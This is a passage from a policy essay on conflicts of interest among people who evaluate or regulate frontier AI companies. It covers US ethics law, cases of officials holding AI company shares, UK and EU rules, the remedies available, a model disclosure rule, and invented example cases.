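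A contract with one company is a "particular matter", and so is an investigation of that company. A rule can also be one if it focuses on a small, identifiable group of companies, as a rule for developers of frontier AI would. A policy for the whole economy, such as a tax credit for research, is too broad to count.

Federal regulations exempt small holdings in listed companies:

- In a matter that involves specific parties, such as a contract, the official may own up to $15,000 of shares in the companies concerned.
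- In a matter that affects a whole industry, she may own up to $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them together.
- Diversified investment funds are exempt whatever their value.

Shares in a private company have no such exemption, so owning even $100 of them can trigger the bar. Because Anthropic is now listed on the stock market, an official who owns $10,000 of its shares can take part in the government's tests of its models, which would have been a crime in October. The exemption for funds also lets an official whose only stake in AI companies is through an index fund draft rules for the whole industry.

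An official whose holdings exceed the limits can recuse herself or sell. Selling $1,000,000 of shares that cost her almost nothing could bring a federal tax bill of up to about $238,000. A certificate of divestiture from OGE lets her postpone the tax if she puts the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. This removes a reason to keep the shares, but evaluators cannot offer their staff the same deferral.

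The third option is a waiver, which lets her work on the matter if the official who appointed her decides in writing that her interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect her service. For an expert on a federal advisory committee, the test is whether the government's need for the expert outweighs the potential conflict. The public can request copies of these waivers, but the person who received one may already be working on the matter by then.

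### Former employers

Even after selling her shares, a new official is subject to the impartiality rule (5 CFR 2635.502), under which she has a "covered relationship" with anyone she worked for in the past year. She should stay out of a matter in which her former employer is a party if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality, unless her agency authorises her to take part. The rule does not cover regulations for a whole industry, so she could help to write safety rules for all frontier developers, including her former employer.

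A second rule, 5 CFR 2635.503, covers special payments from a former employer. If the employer knew that a future official was in line for a government job and decided to give her more than $10,000 outside its normal pay and benefits, she must stay out of matters in which that company is a party for two years from the date of the payment. The rule would apply if an AI company let $200,000 of a departing policy adviser's unvested shares vest early as a favour, but not if it paid her severance under its standard policy.

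The impartiality rule has two passages that could apply to a non-disparagement agreement. One counts a current "business, contractual or other financial relationship" as a covered relationship. The agreement is a contract, though the words "other financial" suggest that the rule's drafters had commercial dealings in mind. Under the other passage, officials should consult their agency if any other circumstance might raise doubts about their impartiality. An ethics officer who knew about the agreement could therefore order a recusal, but the officer would not learn of it from the disclosure forms.

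### An adviser with unsold shares and a promise of silence

Suppose an adviser leaves a private AI company and six months later joins the Commerce Department's AI testing office, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). She holds $1,000,000 of vested shares in the company. She also received $40,000 in severance under its standard policy, in return for a lifelong promise not to criticise it.

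| Tie | Does she report it? | Does it require recusal? | What escapes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past job | Yes | Usually, from matters in which the company is a party, for another six months | Industry-wide rules from the start, and everything after six months |
| Shares | Yes, with a range of values only on Form 278e | Yes, from company matters and rules for frontier developers, until she sells or gets a waiver | Policies too broad to count as a particular matter |
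| Severance already paid | Yes, as income | No | The promise she gave in return |
| Confidentiality agreement | No | Not automatically | Her silence about what she knows |
| Non-disparagement clause | No | Not automatically | Her reluctance to criticise the company, indefinitely |

At first the shares cause her the most trouble. She cannot test the company's models or work on a standard that would affect the company, which rules out much of what the office does. She also may not be able to test a competitor's model if the result would directly and predictably change the value of her shares, though that is often hard to establish. Her manager has to plan her work around the recusal.

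Recusal may be harder than it sounds. CAISSI's staff have begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If an adviser there receives requests from people outside her normal chain of command, they may not know which subjects she has to avoid. She is responsible for refusing that work either way, but a recusal works better when everyone who assigns her work knows about it.

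Three months after she joins, the company holds a tender offer and she sells all her shares. They no longer trigger the criminal bar, so she can start drafting rules for frontier developers the next day. Three months later, a year has passed since she left the company, and the restriction arising from her past job ends too, so her agency can ask her to lead an evaluation of her former employer's latest model.

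She has followed every rule and disclosed everything the forms asked about, but she still cannot criticise the company without risking a lawsuit. A court might well refuse to enforce such a promise against an official doing her job, but she may not want to test that. If she calls the model's safeguards "adequate" when she would otherwise have called them "poor", neither her colleagues nor the public have any reason to suspect that the promise influenced her.

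The law does not require officials to declare a non-disparagement clause with no payment attached, because its drafters were concerned with money and such a clause has no cash value. This omission does little harm for most officials, but it matters more in an office that exists to find fault with a handful of companies and recruits from them.

If the adviser were less senior, the public would also know nothing about her shares. Her ethics officer would see the company's name on Form 450 but not the value of her stake. The name is enough to apply section 208 while the company is private, but after a stock market listing the officer would have to ask for the value to find out whether she was over the $15,000 limit.

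### David Sacks's waivers

The best-known recent waivers went to David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom President Trump chose as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks took the job as a special government employee, a category for experts who serve temporarily. He received no government pay and kept working in private industry.

Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings after his appointment, including at least $85 million that belonged to him personally (Weiss, 2025, *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*). The White House then gave him two waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. According to *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), a *New York Times* investigation, the waivers stated that he had sold or was selling most of his assets in both fields, and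 that the rest were too small to influence his work. The investigation found that he still had hundreds of technology investments.

The cryptocurrency waiver, dated 5 March 2025, covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", as quoted in The Lever's *Trump issues ethics waiver for his AI crypto czar*. He could therefore work on rules for the industry, though that wording would not cover a decision about a single company. A White House adviser deals mostly with industry-wide rules, which can affect every holding in a portfolio at once.

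Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked objective analysis. In The Public's Radio's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*, she compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance", because under them the government would not prosecute Sacks for conduct that would normally break the law. NPR (2025) reported that Sacks dismissed the criticism on his podcast and said he had divested hundreds of millions of dollars.

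Both sides can be right about the sales, because an official who sells 99% of a $200 million portfolio has given up a great deal but still has $2 million, more than 130 times the $15,000 exemption. But whether an official qualifies for a waiver depends partly on their total wealth, as well as the amount they still hold. A $2 million stake might matter less to a very rich official than $50,000 would to one with little else saved.

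Outsiders could not settle the question because they could not see the full list of what Sacks still owned. A letter to OGE on the Senate Banking Committee's website objected that his Form 278e was not public, so nobody could check the factual claims in the waiver.

A special government employee may work up to 130 days a year, or two and a half days a week. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) announced that she and seven other Democratic and independent members of Congress were investigating whether Sacks had exceeded this limit. They argued in a letter that the limit was especially important for him because of the scale of his conflicts of interest. A time limit does little about a conflict while the official is in office, but it stops a temporary post with looser rules from becoming permanent.

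### Emil Michael's xAI shares

Emil Michael held shares in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, when he took charge of research and engineering at the Pentagon in May 2025. In July, the Pentagon selected xAI's Grok as one of four commercial AI tools for the military. Michael later sold the shares. International Business Times UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* reports that the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) issued him a certificate of divestiture on 18 December and puts the sale at $24 million. That figure is uncertain because disclosure forms give only ranges.

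OGE can issue a certificate only if a sale is reasonably necessary to comply with ethics rules, so the certificate implies that the government considered Michael's sale reasonably necessary. Critics have focused on the seven months before the certificate, when the Pentagon announced two deals involving xAI while Michael, a senior Pentagon official, owned shares in the company. International Business Times UK also pointed out that because xAI was private, no clear record shows how Michael acquired the stake, what it was worth then or who bought it.

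He could lawfully have kept the shares during those months if he recused himself from decisions about xAI, because Section 208 applies only when an official takes part in a matter. The certificate does not show whether he recused himself. Officials who need Senate confirmation sign a public ethics agreement that lists what they will sell and when they will recuse themselves. Outsiders can check the sales against records, but they usually cannot check the recusals, because there is no public register of the meetings officials miss.

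Selling shares also removes a conflict of interest only from the date of the sale. An official who helps choose a company's product in July and sells his shares at a higher price in December has already benefited. The date of a divestment therefore matters as much as whether it happened, and a new official should have to recuse herself from decisions about the company from her first day in office until she sells.

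### Unpaid advisers, fellows and legislative staff

Section 208 applies to special government employees whether or not they are paid. Most file the confidential form. They are not eligible for a certificate of divestiture, so an adviser on a short appointment has to pay any capital gains tax if she sells her holdings. This makes a waiver more attractive to both her and the agency.

Some members of federal advisory committees serve as representatives of an industry or another group, not as government employees. Section 208 does not apply to them because everyone expects them to argue for that group's interests. An AI company's policy director could serve on this basis, and the conflict would be obvious as long as the committee identified the director as a representative and not a neutral expert.

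Fellows' duties depend on how they join. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or qualifying non-profit can lend someone to a federal agency and keep paying her salary. The conflict of interest laws treat her as a federal employee during the assignment. If she is still employed by her home institution, section 208 also treats its interests as her own, so a fellow from an evaluator such as METR would have to stay out of decisions about government contracts with METR. Other fellowships pay people to work in congressional offices, where section 208 does not apply.

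Under Congress's own rules, highly paid staff file public financial reports, but junior staff, who often draft the first version of a bill, usually do not. The Senate requires many committee staff to sell substantial holdings that their committee's work could directly affect, unless its ethics committee permits them to keep the shares. Staff in a senator's personal office have no equivalent duty to sell. An aide in a personal office could therefore keep $1,000,000 of AI company shares while helping to write an AI safety bill, whereas a committee aide might have to sell them.

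### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its permanent staff are civil servants. Under the Civil Service Management Code, departments must make staff report business interests and shareholdings that they could further through their official position, including any they know their immediate family holds. The department can then tell them to sell the interest or change how they manage it.

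The British rules rely more on managers' judgement than the American ones. They have no list of exempt amounts and no close equivalent of section 208, so the usual penalty for hiding a shareholding is disciplinary. This flexibility can help a small technical institute. A manager can let a former AI company employee advise on how a model works but exclude her from drawing the conclusions, without deciding whether the evaluation is a "particular matter". But a manager who badly needs her expertise may be too lenient, and outsiders will not find out.

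The general duty to declare conflicts is broad enough to cover a non-disparagement clause, although the code does not mention one. As with Transluce's policy, a new recruit has to realise that the clause is relevant. A manager could ask her whether she has signed one, and her answer would remain confidential.

The public can see little of what the institute's staff declare. Departments publish the interests of board members and some details of senior civil servants' paid outside work. A researcher's old shares in an AI company would not ordinarily appear in either. The government was more open about the first chair, Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies. When it appointed him in 2023 to lead the taskforce that became the institute, it announced that he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models, the kind of general-purpose model the taskforce was to examine.

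### The EU's scientific panel

Under the European Union's AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts advises the European AI Office on general-purpose models and can alert it to one that may pose a systemic risk. Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Each member must make a public declaration of interests, and the AI Office must manage any conflicts.

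A test of independence from all providers closes the gap in AEF-1 that lets an evaluator's staff hold shares in a competitor. How the test applies to former employees is less clear. Someone who left OpenAI three years ago and sold her shares may well qualify, but she is arguably not independent if she is still bound by a promise not to criticise the company. The Act does not specify what a declaration must contain, so it neither requires nor rules out disclosing such a promise.

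The general rules for EU officials apply to the AI Office's staff. They must tell their employer about actual or potential conflicts of interest when they are recruited, and may not handle a matter in which a personal interest could impair their independence. Their declarations are generally not public. Panel members must disclose their interests publicly, even though they can only advise the office and its officials decide what to do with the advice.

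## Costs, alternatives and a rule tested on hard cases

Premise 6 is that disclosure does enough good to justify its burdens, and that no other remedy would do better. The burdens fall mostly on the people who declare their ties, and a carefully drafted rule can reduce several of them.

### Objections and replies

Disclosure also reduces privacy. An evaluator on an ordinary salary may not want relatives, fundraisers or thieves to learn that she owns $1,000,000 of AI company shares. Disclosure could also reveal the finances of her husband, who didn't choose a job that requires it. But most of the benefit remains if the details stay private. Her employer needs the exact amount to decide what she may work on, while readers need only the company's name, the kind of tie and a rough range. The survey by Barrios and colleagues suggests that readers would make little use of a more exact figure. Some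 privacy is still lost, especially in a team of six, where colleagues can guess whose shares they are.

The field might also lose experts it can't replace. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Suppose there are 300 and 60 of them have ties to AI companies. Banning all 60 would remove a fifth of the field's staff. A duty to disclose would remove 2% if one in ten of the 60 left rather than declare a tie. The loss of experts is therefore a much stronger objection to bans than to disclosure.

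Brundage and colleagues would limit the loss by varying the rule according to each person's role. A lead auditor could not hold direct equity in the company, while others on the team could keep their shares if they declared them. Someone who had recently left the company could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the lead might be in charge in name only while the subcontractor did the real work. They would partly address this by making the lead sign the findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

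Disclosure also casts suspicion on honest people. Some participants in Sah and Feiler's lottery experiment turned down good advice once they knew that the adviser would profit from it. An evaluator whose shares have never influenced her can't prove it, and readers can't check. Peer reviewers are better able to check for bias. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a RAND paper whose authors had declared conflicts of interest, describes how its reviewers did this. They read the full conflict statement before they started, and RAND asked them whether the interviews, workshops or scoring could have favoured the authors' interests and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

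The RAND paper cites research in which reviewers who knew about conflicts scrutinized the work more closely. The experiment at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* found no effect on reviewers' scores, but those reviewers weren't told how to use the declarations. RAND's reviewers had specific questions to answer. That approach seems more promising, though it needs its own trial. If it works, an honest evaluator benefits from declaring her shares, because a colleague can report finding no sign that they influenced her.

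Readers of a long disclosure form may miss a million-dollar shareholding listed after nine conference dinners. But people filling in a short form may leave out ties they consider irrelevant, and doctors were poor judges of relevance. Writing two documents avoids both problems. The evaluator lists every tie for an ethics officer, who then writes two or three sentences for the public, with the most serious tie first.

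A declaration can also give false reassurance, because everyone involved may feel that it has dealt with the conflict. At least one person declared a conflict at most of the FDA meetings that Lurie and colleagues examined, but hardly anyone stood aside. Many of those ties may have been harmless, but a completed form doesn't show that anybody considered whether they were. A rule could require employers to decide how to handle each serious tie and publish the decision with the declaration, for example: "She owns shares in the company and did not help to write the conclusions."

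The hardest objection to answer is that some contracts forbid disclosure. An evaluator can refuse to sign such a contract in the future, but if she has already signed one, she can't declare it without breaching it. Her employer's policy doesn't override the contract, though a statute could make the secrecy term unenforceable against anyone who reveals only that the agreement exists. Until a legislature passes such a statute, she needs the company's permission to disclose the contract.

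### What each remedy fixes

No single remedy deals with every tie. The table shows what each does about four common problems.

| Remedy | Shares | Promise not to criticise | Hope of a job | Company pays the evaluator's employer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Remain, but readers know | Remains, but readers know | Remains, but readers know | Continues, but readers know | Privacy, and some undeserved distrust |
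| Recusal | Can't affect this evaluation | Can't affect this evaluation | Can't affect this evaluation | No help unless the whole organisation stands aside | The team loses her expertise |
| Divestment | Gone | No effect | No effect | No effect | Tax and lost gains; sometimes impossible |
| Cooling-off period | No effect | No effect | Weaker | No effect | Narrower careers, harder recruitment |
| Pooled or public funding | No effect | No effect | No effect | Ends | Needs a law or an agreement among companies |
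| Release by the company | No effect | Gone | No effect | No effect | The company has to agree |

Cooling-off periods are politically difficult. An early draft of California's AB 1405, the companion to SB 813, would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bans them from seeking or negotiating a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could start talks the day after finishing. The law still bars audit firms from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. From 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law will have to register and follow these rules.

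Charnock and colleagues support cooling-off periods but warn that they could make it harder to recruit evaluators. They cite banking supervision, nuclear power and auditing as fields that have rules on cooling-off or rotation. These examples show that such rules are workable, but not how much bias they prevent. Rotation addresses a different problem, which is that evaluators grow familiar with the company's staff, but it also means that each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems. If an organisation has too few people to rotate, Charnock and colleagues suggest that those of its staff who don't work inside the company should regularly review the findings.

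### Paying evaluators from a common pool

The best measurement of what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment on 473 industrial plants, run with the state's pollution regulator, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Each plant normally hired its own auditor to measure its pollution. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Despite these safeguards, many plants paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take the readings.

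The researchers changed four things for a random half of the plants. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team made unannounced visits to repeat a random sample of the readings, and every auditor knew the chance of a repeat was 20%. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by the repeat visits.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. A disclosure rule would have added little to the old system, because the regulator, the auditors and the plants all knew who paid whom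 and agreed that the results were unreliable.

The four changes were made together, so the experiment can't show how much the pool would have achieved without the repeat visits. A pool for AI evaluators might achieve much less without repeat tests. A second team can rerun a set of test questions, much as it can repeat a pollution reading, but it can't as easily repeat a judgement about whether a company monitors its AI agents well enough.

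Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggested that each leading AI company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to such a pool. They put each contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues doubt that a voluntary fund would be secure and want a law to make companies pay. They also want an administrator that neither the companies nor the evaluators govern. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, but the board still relies on Meta for further money.

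Brundage and colleagues add insurers and business customers to the list of possible payers, but recommend none of them yet because there is so little evidence. Governments can also pay, as Britain does through the UK institute, whose budget Brundage and colleagues put at £66 million a year. Public money ends the dependence on companies, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that a government body is subject to political shifts, funding restrictions and salary caps.

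California's enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lets evaluators accept market rates from the company they assess, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. Evaluators must report changes in their funding every year. These rules stop a company from paying for a particular result, but not from hiring a more lenient evaluator next time.

### Should the duty fall on the company?

A pool would not affect a promise that an evaluator made years ago to a former employer. Some people argue that the company should have to deal with such a promise, since it wrote the clause.

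The company has the easier task. It has a copy of every agreement, and a standard letter can release hundreds of people, as OpenAI's emails in 2024 showed. An individual may have lost her copy, be unable to afford a lawyer, or be barred from mentioning the agreement at all. The company also loses little by releasing people, because it keeps the protection of defamation law and confidentiality agreements and gives up only the power to punish lawful criticism. Open Payments puts the duty on drug companies for similar reasons.

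At least one AI company has accepted most of the principle. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, quotes a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. Under that framework, evaluators would have to protect confidential information but otherwise "should generally not be restricted in what they can publish", including concerns about the company's behaviour during the review. A company could not easily support that rule while holding an evaluator to an old promise not to criticise it.

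There are good arguments on the other side. A company doesn't know when a former employee has become an evaluator unless somebody tells it. It can't report the former employee's husband's job at a competitor, or shares that she holds through a broker. It may also have paid her, say, $40,000 in severance for her silence, in which case a compulsory release lets her keep the money and takes away what the company bought. If each side promised not to criticise the other, release is more complicated still, because she may not want to free the company to criticise her.

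A release that the company grants as a favour could also create a new conflict of interest. The company might release people it expects to be friendly and take months to answer everyone else, and those it released might feel grateful just as they started to evaluate it.

These arguments count against making the company solely responsible, but not against giving it a share of the duty. The individual can declare her ties, and the company can confirm them and release her. The release should be automatic, so that nobody feels indebted to the company for it. It could also cover only what she says as an evaluator or official, so that the company keeps most of the protection it paid for. She could call its safeguards poor in an evaluation, but she still couldn't attack her former manager on a podcast.

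### A model rule

The rule below is illustrative, and no legislature or standards body has adopted it. Most of it comes from existing rules. The main addition is the company's duty in point 9.

1. Everyone who runs, interprets or writes up an evaluation of an AI company declares their ties. So does every official who drafts, advises on or enforces rules for AI.
2. They declare shares and options, jobs and other paid work, job offers and talks, promises not to criticise, and confidentiality agreements, including any right to review what they publish. This covers every AI company, not just the one under evaluation. Diversified funds don't count.
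3. Past jobs, payments and shareholdings count for four years. A contract counts for as long as it binds the person.
4. The shares and jobs of a spouse, partner or dependant count too. A tie through another relative or a close friend counts if the person knows about it and a reasonable outsider would want to.
5. The full declaration goes to an ethics officer before the work starts. The public gets a short version, which gives the company, the kind of tie, its rough value and what the officer decided.
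6. The officer asks the companies to confirm shares and contracts, and investigates a random fifth of declarations each year. A reviewer without ties looks for signs that a declared tie influenced the work.
7. People report job offers and talks the same day and other changes within two weeks. They confirm the whole declaration every year.
8. Nobody decides the conclusions about a company while they or their spouse or partner own its shares. Nobody does any work on a company while they are discussing a job there. Nobody evaluates their own work.
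9. An AI company releases anyone who takes an oversight job from promises not to criticise it, for whatever they say in that job, and from promises to hide such agreements. It does so in a signed letter that it can't withdraw. Until the letter arrives, the person does no work on that company.
10. Someone who makes an honest mistake publishes a correction. Someone who knowingly hides a tie leaves the project, and a colleague reviews their earlier work. An organisation that helped to hide the tie can lose its registration, after notice and a chance to respond.

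The four-year period matches the one that *PNAS* uses. The random checks follow the Gujarat experiment, and the use of a reviewer follows RAND's procedure. The bans on job talks and on evaluating one's own work, and the process for removing an organisation from the register, resemble those in AB 1405. The deadlines are shorter than California's 90-day limit for auditors to update their registration details. METR's first embedded assessment took three weeks, so an evaluator with 90 days to report a new tie could finish and publish a similar assessment before reporting the tie.

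An evaluation organisation could adopt nearly all of this without a new law. It couldn't force a company to sign the letter in point 9, but it could keep the person off that company's evaluations until the company signed.

### Five invented people

Ruth left a private AI company two years ago with $1,000,000 of vested shares, which she can't sell until the next tender offer. Disclosure alone is not enough, because a damaging report would cost her money whether or not readers knew about the shares. The model rule lets her explain to colleagues how the company trains its models, but someone else has to decide the conclusions. A promise to sell at the first opportunity would help only after the sale. Until then it might make things worse, since she would want the price to be high on the day she sells.

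Reasonable people would disagree about whether Ruth should be on the team. Brundage and colleagues would allow it if she declared the shares and did not lead, but Kalkar and colleagues endorse full recusal for anyone with direct equity in the company. The stricter rule seems better if someone else knows the system nearly as well as she does. Reasonable people might also disagree about whether she should help evaluate the company's competitors, because a bad result for a competitor could make her richer.

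Owen signed a lifelong promise not to criticise his old employer and another not to mention the first. He owns no shares. He can't disclose the agreement without breaking it, and even if he could, readers wouldn't learn what he was holding back, so he needs a release from his old employer. His new employer can make this easier by sending the same release request to every AI company whenever it hires someone who used to work there, so that Owen can get his release without revealing anything. If his old employer refuses to sign, he works on other companies, and his colleagues write any passage that compares them with it.

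Some people would tell Owen to speak up anyway, because a court would probably not enforce the promise and the public has a right to know. Others would reply that he would have to pay for the lawsuit, and that evaluators need a reputation for keeping agreements so that companies will trust them with secrets. The second view is more convincing as long as he can avoid the problem by staying off the evaluation. It is less convincing if he learns of a serious danger that nobody else is likely to report.

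Last year an AI company paid Marta, a consultant, $60,000 for three months' work on the physical security of its data centres. She signed an ordinary NDA that protects technical details, gives the company no right to review her writing and doesn't stop her from criticising it. If she now evaluates how the company's latest model handles medical questions, disclosure is enough. The public version of her disclosure could read: "She advised the company on data centre security in 2025 for a fee of between $50,000 and $100,000, and still owes it a duty of confidentiality."

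She could not evaluate the security of those data centres, because she would be assessing her own work. She should also withdraw if she knows something confidential that makes a draft conclusion misleading, and the NDA shouldn't stop her from doing so without giving a reason. A harder question is whether she hopes for another contract. Consultants depend on repeat business, so some people would make her wait a year before evaluating any client. AB 1405's 12-month wait applies to people the company employed, and may not cover a consultant. A wait seems excessive after one small contract, but not if the company provided half of her income.

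Colin evaluates models, and his wife is an engineer at one of the companies his organisation tests. She owns $400,000 of its shares. The rule treats her shares as his, so he may not decide the conclusions about that company. Kalkar and colleagues would take him off the evaluation altogether, as would US federal law if he were an official. Removing him seems right even though he owns none of the shares, because a damaging report could lower their value and cost his wife her salary. He can't remove the conflict by selling the shares, because they are hers, and it would be unfair to expect her to resign.

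People might disagree more if she had no shares and worked in the company's canteen. Her salary would still depend on the company, but hardly on the result of one evaluation, so disclosure and a careful reviewer might be enough. People might also disagree about what to do if Colin ran the organisation, because he could stay out of the evaluation and still decide the budget and promotions of the people who carried it out. A board member could make those decisions instead, but the team would know they would work for Colin again afterwards.

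Ingrid is two months into a four-month embedded assessment when the company offers her a job that pays $150,000 a year more. If she wants to consider it, the model rule requires more than disclosure. She must tell the ethics officer that day and leave the assessment, and a colleague must check what she has written so far. When METR published its November assessment, it disclosed that a member of its team was discussing a job with Anthropic. The model rule would have required that person to leave the team or end the talks.

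If Ingrid turns the offer down at once, taking her off the assessment could do harm, because a company could then remove its toughest evaluator just by offering her a job. It seems better to keep her on, publish the offer and have a colleague review her conclusions, although the company might repeat the offer once her report is out.

Legislators left that possibility open when they removed the 12-month wait from AB 1405. If Ingrid expects to stay in the job until a fixed date five years away, it is worth $750,000 more to her than her present one. A one-year wait would reduce that to $600,000, still a strong reason to please the company. A wait long enough to remove the temptation would also deter many people from becoming evaluators, so the right length depends on how easily the organisation could replace them.
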